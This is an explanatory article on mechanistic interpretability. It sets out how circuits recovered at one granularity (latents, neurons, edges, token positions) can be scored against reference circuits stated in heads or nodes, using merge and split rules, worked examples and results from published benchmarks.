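# Comparing recovered circuits with reference circuits stated at a different granularity, and giving partial credit

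## Circuits, reference circuits and the units they are stated in

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers take to carry out one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. People first found circuits by hand, and several methods now search for them automatically. To judge such a method, researchers compare the circuit it returns (the recovered circuit) with one they treat as correct (the reference circuit). This is easy when both list the same kind of part, but often they do not. For example, a method may return a few dozen learned directions where the reference lists 26 attention heads. The score then depends on how much credit researchers decide to give for finding a direction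 inside a head.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each token position. This vector passes through every layer of the model, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). All of them take the stream as input and add their output back to it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as follows, leaving out biases and normalisation:

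x(i+1) = x(i) + Σ Δ_head(x(i)) + Δ_MLP(x_mid(i))

Here x(i) is the stream as it enters the layer, the sum runs over the layer's heads, and x_mid(i) is the stream after the heads add their updates. The final vector is therefore the input embedding plus the updates from every component in the model.

An attention head moves information between token positions. It compares a query computed at the current position with a key at each position it can attend to, which gives a set of weights called the attention pattern. It then sums the values at those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer hidden one, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the stream. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of that hidden vector. GPT-2 small, the model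 used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

### A circuit as a graph

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths by which one component's output reaches another's input. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a head in layer 9 can directly use the output of a head in layer 2, and the graph has an edge for each such pair. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

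*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used search method that works backwards from the model's output. At each edge, ACDC replaces the activation with the one from a corrupted prompt that does not elicit the behaviour, then measures how much the model's output distribution changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

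Researchers have to choose the nodes before they search for a circuit. Conmy and colleagues treat this choice as a separate step in the usual workflow, in which the researcher picks the granularity (how fine the units are) and may change it later. Two careful studies of the same behaviour in the same model can therefore produce lists of nodes with no entry in common.

### The units, from coarse to fine

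| Unit | What one unit is | What contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | All heads of a layer, its MLP, or both | The model |
| Head | One attention head | Its layer |
| Query, key or value input | One of the three inputs through which a head takes in the stream | Its head |
| Component at a token position | One head or MLP at one place in the prompt | Its component |
| Neuron | One hidden coordinate of an MLP | Its MLP |
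| Subspace | A set of directions in some activation vector | That vector, possibly across many neurons or heads |
| Latent | One learned unit of a sparse autoencoder | Depends on which activations the autoencoder was trained on |

The table lists units roughly from coarse to fine, but not every pair of units can be ranked this way. A head can be divided by token position or by its query, key and value inputs, and neither division refines the other. Neurons belong to MLPs, so a list of neurons cannot be a finer version of a list of heads.

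Subspaces and latents are harder to assign to particular heads or neurons. A direction in an MLP's hidden vector can be spread over hundreds of neurons, and a direction in the residual stream can receive contributions from heads in several layers. One reason to expect this is superposition, in which a vector represents more features than it has dimensions, leaving too few neurons for each feature to have its own. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. If it is trained on the output of a single head, all its latents belong to that head, but latents learned from the residual stream have no parent head, so any rule that assigns them one needs further justification.

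This mismatch occurs in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses sparse features to study GPT-2 small on a task whose established analysis is stated in attention heads. The task was chosen partly because the earlier literature allows a comparison.

### Where reference circuits come from

The most certain references come from models that someone wrote as programs. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. The compiler

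1. traces the program into a graph of operations;
2. works out which values each variable can take;
3. translates each operation separately, elementwise operations into MLPs and "select-aggregate" operations, which move information between positions, into attention heads;
4. assigns these blocks to layers;
5. gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, which nothing else uses;
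6. writes out the weight matrices.

One of their programs, frac_prevs, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input embeddings, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP computes the marker, and a single attention head averages it over the preceding positions. The reference for this model can therefore be a list of two components or a list of two directions, both true by construction. The compiler's record gives the translation between the two lists, but naturally trained models come with no such record.

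Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*, though, that compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition, so a method tuned on them may be poorly suited to ordinary networks. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to contain a known circuit. The training uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but overwrite one node's activations with those from another input. They make the same swap in the high-level program and in the matching part of the new network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. Parts outside the intended circuit can still contribute to the answer, so their stricter version also swaps activations in those parts and penalises any change in the answer. They trained the 16 main models until both tests succeeded on all validation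 data.

InterpBench defines its reference circuits in terms of heads and MLPs for 85 of its 86 models. The remaining model has six layers of four heads and implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, with each node mapped to an entire layer, so a method that picked the wrong head in the right layer would make no error by that reference. Gupta and colleagues leave references at the level of subspaces to future work, and they did not test sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for the results to be meaningful. They also report that zeroing nodes outside the circuit changes the output, which may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although they add that zeroing is widely considered unreliable. The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, mapped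 query, key and value inputs to their parent heads and then discarded 48 of the models as duplicates because their circuits matched those of eight others.

The third source is published hand analyses, the best known of which is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the output, by replacing a head's activations only along its direct path to the output with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. They then looked for heads that affect those heads, and kept working backwards through the model. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, each with a role. For instance, duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice,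 S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output.

The nodes of this reference are pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all such pairs. Later work often scores against the heads alone, or against the edges between them. The reference omits MLPs because Wang and colleagues chose not to intervene on them. In their early tests, the model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together. A method that returns MLP neurons for IOI may well have found something real, but this reference contains nothing to match it against.

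### Precision, recall, the Jaccard index and faithfulness

Write C for the set of recovered units and R for the set of reference units.

- Precision is |C ∩ R| / |C|, the share of recovered units that are in the reference. It falls when a method returns extra parts.
- Recall is |C ∩ R| / |R|, the share of reference units that the method recovered. It falls when a method misses parts, and a method that returns the whole model gets full marks.
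- The Jaccard index is |C ∩ R| / |C ∪ R|, the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. Some papers call it intersection over union. It penalises both kinds of error at once.
- Faithfulness needs no reference. It is the closeness of the circuit's output to the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced, whether by zeros, by averages or by activations from another prompt.

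The first three scores make sense only if C and R contain the same kind of unit. Faithfulness doesn't require this, but it depends on what the replacement is. For example, Yavuz found that zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while filling the same neurons with their values from other questions changed almost nothing.

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the right and wrong names. The full model's average is 3.56 and the circuit differs from it by 0.46, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance. A leaner circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, differed by only 0.1. But it did worse when they knocked out further heads at random or by class, so they also require completeness, meaning that the circuit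 and the model should still behave alike after such knockouts. The larger circuit did not fully meet this requirement either, since a search for the sets of heads whose removal would best expose a mismatch found differences of up to 3.09.

### Why no reference for a trained model is provably unique

All of this assumes that the reference circuit is correct. Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about hand-found circuits such as the one for IOI, which do not fully reproduce the model and so may not be what it really uses.

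Even a complete analysis may not give a unique answer to where a computation is, what each part does or which directions carry it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through very small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, one circuit had several interpretations, and several subspaces fitted the same algorithm equally well.

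In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues penalised their search for reusing edges and found two subgraphs that both solve IOI on every example. The first has 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, and they share 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. If the first were the reference, a method that returned the second would score 7.4% for precision and 8.3% for recall. However, Chen and colleagues set all other edges to zero, a harsh condition under which a subgraph may work in a way it never does inside the intact model. When they removed only the first subgraph, accuracy was 46%, below chance, although nearly all of the second remained, so the second is not a redundant copy that runs alongside the first. The 4.1% also measures overlap in edges, and two subgraphs that share few edges may still share many heads.

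A gentler intervention on neurons gives similar evidence. Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, overwrote their activations with those from a related question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Of the 28 questions where overwriting the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, 17 had two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it alone. Trained models also have backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, performance dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites such backup heads as a complication for the notion of a unique circuit.

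A low score against a hand-made reference can therefore mean either that the method failed or that it found another workable circuit. Constructed models reduce this ambiguity, but they are small and artificial.

### An invented example

Later sections also use the following example, whose numbers are invented. A model has 12 heads, H1 to H12. Each head has its own dictionary of 100 latents, trained on that head's output alone, so each of the 1,200 latents has exactly one parent head. The reference circuit is stated in heads and consists of H1 to H4. A method returns ten latents.

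| Head | Role in the reference | Latents returned |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Locates a word | 6 |
| H2 | Locates a word | 2 |
| H3 | Suppresses a rival answer | 1 |
| H4 | Copies the answer | 0 |
| H5 | Not in the reference | 1 |
| H6 to H12 | Not in the reference | 0 |

The reference does not specify which latents inside H1 to H4 matter, or how many. The rule for merging latents into heads determines whether the single latent in H3 is enough to count that head as found, and how much the one in H5 should lower the score.

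## Merging fine units and splitting coarse ones

The invented example has a reference circuit of four heads and a recovered circuit of ten latents, so a researcher must restate one in the other's units before scoring. A merge rule turns latents into heads, and a split rule does the reverse. Recall for the same ten latents ranges from 0.75 down to about 0.02, depending on the rule.

### Merge rules

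Write M(u) for the members of a coarse unit u (here, the 100 latents of one head) and S for the fine units that a method selected. Then n(u) = |S ∩ M(u)| is the number of selected members. A researcher can count u as recovered under any of these conditions:

- any member: n(u) ≥ 1
- at least k members: n(u) ≥ k
- a minimum share of members: n(u) / |M(u)| ≥ p
- a minimum share of attribution: A(S ∩ M(u)) / A(S) ≥ q

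A unit's attribution is an estimate of how much that unit changes the model's output, and A(X) is the sum of the absolute attributions of the units in X.

With any-member merging, the ten latents become H1, H2, H3 and H5. Three of these heads are in the reference, which also has four heads, so precision and recall are both 0.75. If a head must have at least two latents to count, H3 and H5 drop out, which raises precision to 1.0 and lowers recall to 0.5. If the minimum k is anywhere from 3 to 6, only H1 remains and recall is 0.25.

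A minimum share of 5% also leaves only H1, which has six of its 100 latents selected. A share rule is equivalent to a k rule when every coarse unit has the same number of members, but not when sizes differ. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head has 64 output coordinates and an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, so requiring ten members means requiring 16% of a head but only 0.3% of an MLP.

The attribution rule needs a score for each latent. Suppose H1's six latents carry 30% of the total attribution, H2's two carry 20%, H3's single latent carries 40% and H5's carries 10%. With a threshold of 15%, H1, H2 and H3 count as recovered, for a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.75. The k rule could not separate H3 from H5, because each has one latent. A variant divides the attribution of a head's selected latents by that of all its latents, selected or not. This measures how much of the head's own effect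 the method recovered, but a head that hardly affects the output could then pass because of one latent.

### Split rules

The simplest split rule counts every latent in a reference head as correct. The reference then has 400 latents, of which the method found nine. Precision is 0.9 and recall is 9/400, or about 0.02. No list of ten latents could have a recall above 10/400, so the low recall mostly reflects the length of the list. A method would have to return all 400 latents to get a perfect score, although researchers use sparse dictionaries because they expect few latents to matter for any one behaviour.

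A stricter split keeps only the members that pass a causal test. The researcher replaces each latent in the reference heads, measures the change in the output and keeps those whose effect is at least some threshold t:

R_fine = { i : i ∈ M(u) for some u in R, and effect(i) ≥ t }

Suppose twelve latents pass the test: five in H1, three in H2, one in H3 and three in H4. The method finds eight of them: all five in H1, two in H2 and the one in H3. It also returns two other latents, one in H1 that failed the test and one in H5. Its precision is therefore 8/10, or 0.8, and its recall is 8/12, or 0.67.

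| Rule | Recovered | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | H1, H2, H3, H5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| At least two members | H1, H2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least 5% of members | H1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At least 15% of attribution | H1, H2, H3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Split, every member correct | 10 latents, 9 correct | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Split, causal test | 10 latents, 8 correct | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

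The any-member scores show whether the method reached the right heads, which a researcher needs to know when deciding where to look next. But they are easy to inflate. A method that returned one latent from each of the 12 heads would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.33. Requiring two members counts only heads with more than one selected latent. This removes stray selections like the one in H5, but it also removes any head that contributes only through one latent, as may be true of H3.

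The precision of 0.9 from the first split is useful because it measures the share of returned latents that lie in the right heads. The recall from that split measures the share of the latents in those heads that the method returned, which few people would want to know. A sensible report could pair the precision in latents (0.9) with the any-member recall in heads (0.75) and state the units of each.

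Only the causal-test split shows whether the method found the right parts inside the heads, but the new reference it produces has its own weaknesses. Testing one latent at a time will miss latents that back each other up, as heads do in the IOI circuit. If the method selects latents by the same test, the two lists will agree more or less by construction. The latent in H5 counts as an error even if it would have passed, because the researcher tested only latents in the reference heads. Testing all 1,200 latents would fix this last problem, but then the original list of heads would no longer be used.

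### When a merge is legitimate

The rules so far determine when a head counts, but not whether a description in terms of heads correctly summarises what the latents do. The theory of causal abstraction addresses this second question, since it concerns when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, begin with an alignment between the two models. The alignment sorts the fine variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each coarse variable, plus a possibly empty group that the coarse model ignores. It also maps the joint setting of each coarse variable's group to a value of that variable.

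The coarse model H is then an abstraction of the fine model L if, for every intervention i that has a coarse counterpart ω(i),

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here Solve gives the values that all variables take after the intervention, and τ translates fine values into coarse ones. Intervening on the fine model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the coarse model with it. So if two fine settings map to the same coarse value, forcing either one must have the same effect on everything the coarse model describes, because the coarse model gives only one result for that value.

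Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations:

1. Marginalising drops a variable and links its causes directly to its effects.
2. Variable merging combines several variables into one, whose value is the full list of their values.
3. Value merging treats several values of one variable as the same.

They illustrate all three with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three hidden units: Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is half the sum of the hidden units. For inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

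Marginalising Y3 makes the output depend directly on x1 + x2, so Y3's contribution still reaches the output, unlike when Y3 is ablated. Merging Y1 and Y2 into a single variable, whose value is the pair (2, 0), loses no information. Value merging then reduces the pair to one bit, which is 1 if x1 ≥ x2 and 0 otherwise. The coarse model outputs x1 if the bit is 1 and x2 if it is 0.

A merge can fail even in a very simple model. In another of their examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If the coarse model gives both values of X the single label "True", it cannot predict Y, because forcing X to 0 makes Y 2 and forcing X to 1 makes Y 3.

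The last step of the larger-number example can also fail, although Geiger and colleagues present the result as an abstraction. The coarse model is right for every pair of inputs. But suppose we overwrite Y1 and Y2 in the run on 5 and 3 with their values from a run on 9 and 3, which are 6 and 0. The bit is still 1, so the coarse model still outputs 5, while the network outputs half of 6 + 0 + 8, which is 7. The pairs (2, 0) and (6, 0) share a coarse value but have different effects, so the merge holds for interventions on the inputs but not on the hidden units, where circuit researchers mostly intervene.

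The same problem can arise with heads and latents. Putting all 100 of H1's latents into one variable loses nothing, but reducing them to a simple value, such as the position of a word, might. A researcher could check this by finding pairs of prompts for which H1 should have the same value, swapping the head's activations between them, and seeing whether the output stays the same. If it changes, the head carries information that the coarse description leaves out. Merging also widens the method's claim. The method selected six latents in H1, but "H1 is in the circuit" also covers the other 94, and replacing the whole head may have effects that replacing the six does not.

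Exact abstraction is all or nothing, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It requires a distribution over interventions, a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and a way to summarize the similarities, such as averaging them. A common special case is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the coarse and fine models give the same output. It gives the merge itself partial credit, and a low value is a reason to distrust any overlap score that relies on that merge.

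The groups in an alignment cannot overlap, which makes it hard to align units that each use parts of several neurons or heads. Geiger and colleagues handle this by changing coordinates before grouping. In one example, two hidden variables hold two input bits rotated by 20 degrees, so each variable mixes both bits. Reversing the rotation gives two variables that each hold one bit, and a researcher can group these as usual. However, neither new variable belongs to a single original one, so a rule that assigns each to one parent neuron would be arbitrary.

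### Thresholds in practice

An early method for finding heads with sparse autoencoders used a version of the share rule. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained an autoencoder on head outputs from GPT-2 small using only ten prompts. The model could complete half of these correctly, and the other half were altered copies with no right answer. For IOI, the altered copies had a third name where the repeated one should be. For each head and prompt, they recorded only the most active latent, which they call a code. They then scored each head i by

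u(i) = |P(i) \ N(i)| / |P(i) ∪ N(i)|

where P(i) contains the codes that appeared on the normal prompts and N(i) those that appeared on the altered ones. A head with eight codes in total, six of them only on normal prompts, would score 0.75. They treat the division as optional, and without it the score is a plain count of distinctive latents. After rescaling the scores so that they sum to one across heads, they put every head above a threshold into the circuit.

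On three tasks with hand-made references, this method ranked heads better than ACDC and two older methods. O'Neill and Bui measured the ranking over all thresholds, so the result does not depend on choosing a good one. They also found that the best threshold was about the same for IOI and for completing a date with a later year. The method is now mainly of historical interest. It involves no intervention, so a head can score highly because it responds to the repeated name, even if the model does not use that response.

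Later methods search several levels at once, which makes it possible to see how much a merged list hides. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give a mask m between 0 and 1 to every attention block, head, MLP and neuron. Each unit then outputs

m × (its activation on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) × (its activation on a corrupted prompt)

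Training adjusts the masks so that the masked model reproduces the full model's output and scores the right answer above the alternatives, while keeping as few units as possible. Each mask is then set to 0 or 1, and turning off a parent also turns off all its members.

The following counts for GPT-2 small come from adding up their results layer by layer. A head's neurons here are its 64 output coordinates.

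| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | Neurons kept in those heads | MLPs kept (of 12) | Hidden neurons kept in those MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 1,421 of 2,176 (65%) | 6 | 9,735 of 18,432 (53%) |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 1,246 of 2,048 (61%) | 3 | 3,291 of 9,216 (36%) |
| Later year | 9 | 439 of 576 (76%) | 6 | 3,366 of 18,432 (18%) |

On IOI, the coarse masks discard 110 heads and six MLPs. The neuron masks then discard about a third of what remains in the heads and almost half in the MLPs. With any-member merging, the IOI and later-year circuits have six MLPs each, even though the later-year circuit keeps only about a third as many hidden neurons as the IOI circuit.

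A share rule would not describe these circuits well either. The six MLPs in the IOI circuit keep 69%, 52%, 49%, 49%, 47% and 51% of their hidden neurons. A threshold of one half would include three of these MLPs and exclude the other three, even though five of the six are within about five percentage points of each other. No MLP in the later-year circuit keeps more than 29%, so the same threshold would exclude them all, although the circuit completes 99% of the test prompts correctly. A score that relies on such a threshold should therefore be reported at several thresholds.

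Haider and colleagues report much smaller circuits than earlier methods find, but part of the difference comes from a merge rule. The earlier methods return edges, so Haider and colleagues count an MLP as kept if any of its edges survives, subject to a check for isolated parts. Under this any-member merging, two of the three earlier methods keep all 12 MLPs on every task. On IOI, the smaller circuit's output distribution is also further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.47 (zero means identical) against 0.17 for the closest earlier method, while accuracy is about the same.

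### Scoring heads and neurons separately

In the nested masks above, a neuron can be kept only if its head or MLP is kept. A researcher can instead score each level separately, but the results may then be inconsistent across levels. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives each head or MLP one score at node level and separately scores each of its coordinates at neuron level.

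Seth and colleagues compared the two levels on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 70% of the units each time. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) and a variant, EAP-IG. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each activation with its corrupted value would change the output, while EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal activations. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts.

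| Method and level | Units kept | Faithfulness, rest corrupted | Faithfulness, rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, node | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP, neuron | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| EAP-IG, node | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG, neuron | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With EAP-IG, the finer circuit does as well as the coarse one when the remaining units are set to corrupted values, and somewhat worse when they are set to zero. With plain EAP, the finer circuit is worse on both tests, and in the zero test the model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. Seth and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, which matter more at fine granularity. The results come from a single seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

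The comparison covers only faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether the selected neurons lie in the selected heads. Any-member merging would do little to settle this. The neuron total equals 2,048 coordinates for each of the 512 heads plus 8,192 for each of the 16 MLPs. With 70% of all coordinates selected, a head would drop out only if none of its 2,048 coordinates were selected, so the merged circuit would probably contain nearly every head in the model. A k rule with a small k would have the same problem. At this density, only a share or attribution rule could distinguish between heads.

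The word "neuron" can refer to different sets of coordinates. CircuitKIT can score an MLP either at its hidden layer or where it writes to the residual stream, and the hidden layer typically has four times as many coordinates. Haider and colleagues count 64 neurons per head, before the head's output is projected into the residual stream. A share of members is hard to interpret unless the paper states which coordinates it counts.

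### Splitting by token position

Researchers can also divide a head by token position. The IOI reference lists pairs of a head and a position, but most automatic methods return heads or edges without positions, which amounts to including each one at every position. For example, if a reference contains one head at the last token of a 15-token prompt, a method might return that head with no position. Precision is then 1.0 if the researcher merges the reference into heads, but 0.07 if they split the method's answer into positions, because only one of the 15 pairs is correct.

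Position-blind methods usually add up a component's scores over all positions, which is a merge by attribution. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two problems with this. First, positive and negative scores can cancel, which hides important edges and lowers recall. In their example, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below two edges that total 4 and 2, although neither of those ever scores more than 12. Second, the sum favours edges that matter a little in many places, which lowers precision. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at both positions ranks above one that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other.

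To see how common this is, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by EAP score in two ways, one letting opposite signs cancel across positions and the other summing absolute values. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data. For the second problem, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest score at any one position, and the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. These differences do not show which ranking is closer to the true circuit.

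The paper's own method scores each edge separately at each position, including edges that carry information from one position to another. On the later-year task, it matches the faithfulness of a position-blind method with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The comparison counts each edge in the position-blind circuit once per position, which is reasonable because that circuit keeps the edge active at every position.

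This works directly only when all prompts have the same length and layout. For other data, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They score an edge between two spans by adding up the scores of all the token-level edges that run between them, then averaging over prompts:

g_span(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_{e' in e} g_x(e')

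Here D is the set of prompts, and e' runs over the token-level edges in prompt x that belong to e. They merge edges by attribution, then test the resulting circuit by splitting each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges, following the every-member rule. The inner sum keeps the signs, so scores can still cancel within a span, though less so over two or three tokens than over a whole prompt.

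### Objections to comparing different units

One could object to all of this by arguing that a list of heads and a list of latents are different kinds of claim. On this view, researchers should compare heads with heads and latents with latents, and judge everything else by faithfulness, which needs no common unit.

One of the CircuitKIT results supports the objection. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes with 15 heads from the hand-made circuit. EAP found nine of those heads. CD-T, which splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model, found none. Yet its circuit scored 0.89 for faithfulness when the rest of the model was corrupted and 1.00 when the rest was set to zero. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 nodes were MLPs, which the reference does not include, and no merge rule can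 turn an MLP into a head. The lack of overlap is thus at least partly a result of what the reference covers. But the faithfulness scores don't directly prove that those 15 nodes are a good circuit, because they are for a much larger selection of about 70% of all nodes.

The objection holds for units that do not contain one another, such as heads and MLP neurons, and for latents from the residual stream. It is less convincing when every fine unit has exactly one parent. A latent trained on H5's output is not part of H1, whatever it represents. If the reference is correct and complete, a method that returns only latents from H5 has chosen the wrong head, and a researcher can tell this without knowing which latents inside H1 to H4 are the right ones.

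Merging fine units into coarser ones therefore requires less evidence than splitting coarse ones. Merging only requires knowing which head contains each fine unit, while splitting a reference head requires either a causal test of its parts or the implausible assumption that they all matter. But the merged score measures only location, so a method can score well without finding the right computation inside the head.

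Faithfulness cannot fully replace this comparison, because it does not show where two circuits differ. A finer circuit also has an advantage at a given size, since it can drop the unneeded parts of a head that a coarse circuit has to keep whole. Without merging, researchers would have few constructed references for neuron-level methods, because InterpBench states nearly all its circuits in heads and MLPs.

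## Converting between lists of components and lists of connections

Connections are harder to convert than latents with a single parent head, because each connection has a component at both ends. Some references list only components (nodes), while ACDC, EAP and many other methods return connections (edges). To compare the two, researchers first have to decide which connections a list of components implies.

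### Three rules in a small model

Consider a model with heads a and b in its first layer and heads c and d in its second, followed by the output. Excluding edges from the input, it has eight edges. Each of a and b connects to c, d and the output, and each of c and d connects only to the output. The reference circuit consists of a and c, and the analysis behind it describes a single path from a to c to the output. A method returns the edges a→c and c→output.

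| Rule | Edges in the reference | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing edge of each reference node | a→c, a→d, a→output, c→output | 4 | 0.50 |
| Edges between reference nodes, including the output | a→c, a→output, c→output | 3 | 0.67 |
| Only the edges that the reference lists | a→c, c→output | 2 | 1.00 |

The method's precision is 1.0 under every rule. A method that returned all four edges in the top row would have a recall of 1.0 under every rule, but its precision would fall from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5 going down the table. Keeping every outgoing edge therefore favours methods that return long lists, while keeping only the listed edges favours those that return short ones.

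The choice should depend on how researchers tested the reference. If they kept or replaced whole heads, a's normal output reached every later component, so their evidence doesn't single out a→c. Keeping only the listed edges would claim more than they tested. Keeping every outgoing edge would include a→d, which cannot affect the model's output because the test replaces d's output. Keeping only the edges between reference nodes gives the same output with one edge fewer, so it seems the fairest rule for scoring against a reference tested by node. The listed edges are a better choice when researchers tested the edges individually.

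Turning edges into nodes is simpler, since a researcher can list the components at the ends of each edge, but it loses information. The edges a→output and c→output imply that heads a and c work separately, yet they give the same node list as the path a→c→output.

Conmy and colleagues had to convert in the other direction to compare ACDC with two methods that score nodes, so they included every edge that joins two sufficiently important nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that this can make it impossible to rank the edges correctly, because two nodes may both matter while the edge between them does not. In the small model, a→output enters the circuit as soon as a passes the threshold, but a→c enters only when both a and c pass. No threshold can include a→c without a→output, so the method would lose marks even if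 it scored every node correctly.

### Converting InterpBench's references

InterpBench's evaluation code keeps or replaces whole nodes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed its reference circuits as lists of edges for an experiment in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, which tested whether the better of two equally large circuits also scores better on faithfulness. They found that copying the edges in each reference graph could change the computation. Under node-level evaluation, a retained head sends its normal output to every later component. Keeping only the listed edges removes its other connections, including any to other retained nodes, so the circuit has the same nodes but some receive different inputs.

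Geng and colleagues therefore kept the input embedding as a source, matched each retained head and MLP to what it writes into the residual stream, and kept all its outgoing edges. This made the references much larger:

| InterpBench task | Edges copied from the reference graph | Edges after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 30 | 587 |
| 2 | 14 | 177 |
| 82 | 10 | 176 |
| 97 | 20 | 127 |
| 25 | 10 | 72 |

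To check the conversion, they ran the node and edge versions of each reference on two sets of 100 prompts, replacing activations in the rest of the model with those from other prompts, with averages and with zeros. On the ten tasks they used, the two versions gave the same answer at every scored position, and their logits differed by less than 8 × 10⁻¹³, consistent with rounding error. They left out an IOI model whose conversion they could not resolve. The check shows that the two versions are equivalent on these prompts, but not that either is the true mechanism. In a separate test, the ten references gave the intact model's answer 97.33% to 100% of the time.

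The larger references would be a poor basis for measuring recall. A method that returned exactly the 30 edges listed for task 113 would recover only 5% of the 587 edges in the converted reference. Yet, like a→d in the small model, any of the 587 that lead to a node outside the circuit cannot affect the answer. Geng and colleagues instead used the converted references to run the circuits and to set how many edges a search method could return, although the inactive edges make that limit generous.

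### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The same choice arises when researchers test a circuit's faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes two ways of testing a circuit C that a method returned as a set of edges:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal activations only on the edges in C. Every other edge carries the activation from a corrupted prompt.
- Source-level evaluation finds every node with at least one outgoing edge in C, then keeps normal activations on all outgoing edges of those nodes.

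Source-level evaluation can hide a missing connection. Suppose the small model depends on a→c and c→output, but a method returns a→output and c→output. At edge level, c receives a's output from the corrupted prompt, so the circuit will probably fail. At source level, a and c each have a selected edge, so the test also keeps a→c, and the circuit passes because of an edge the method left out. If every component has at least one selected outgoing edge, source-level evaluation runs the full model.

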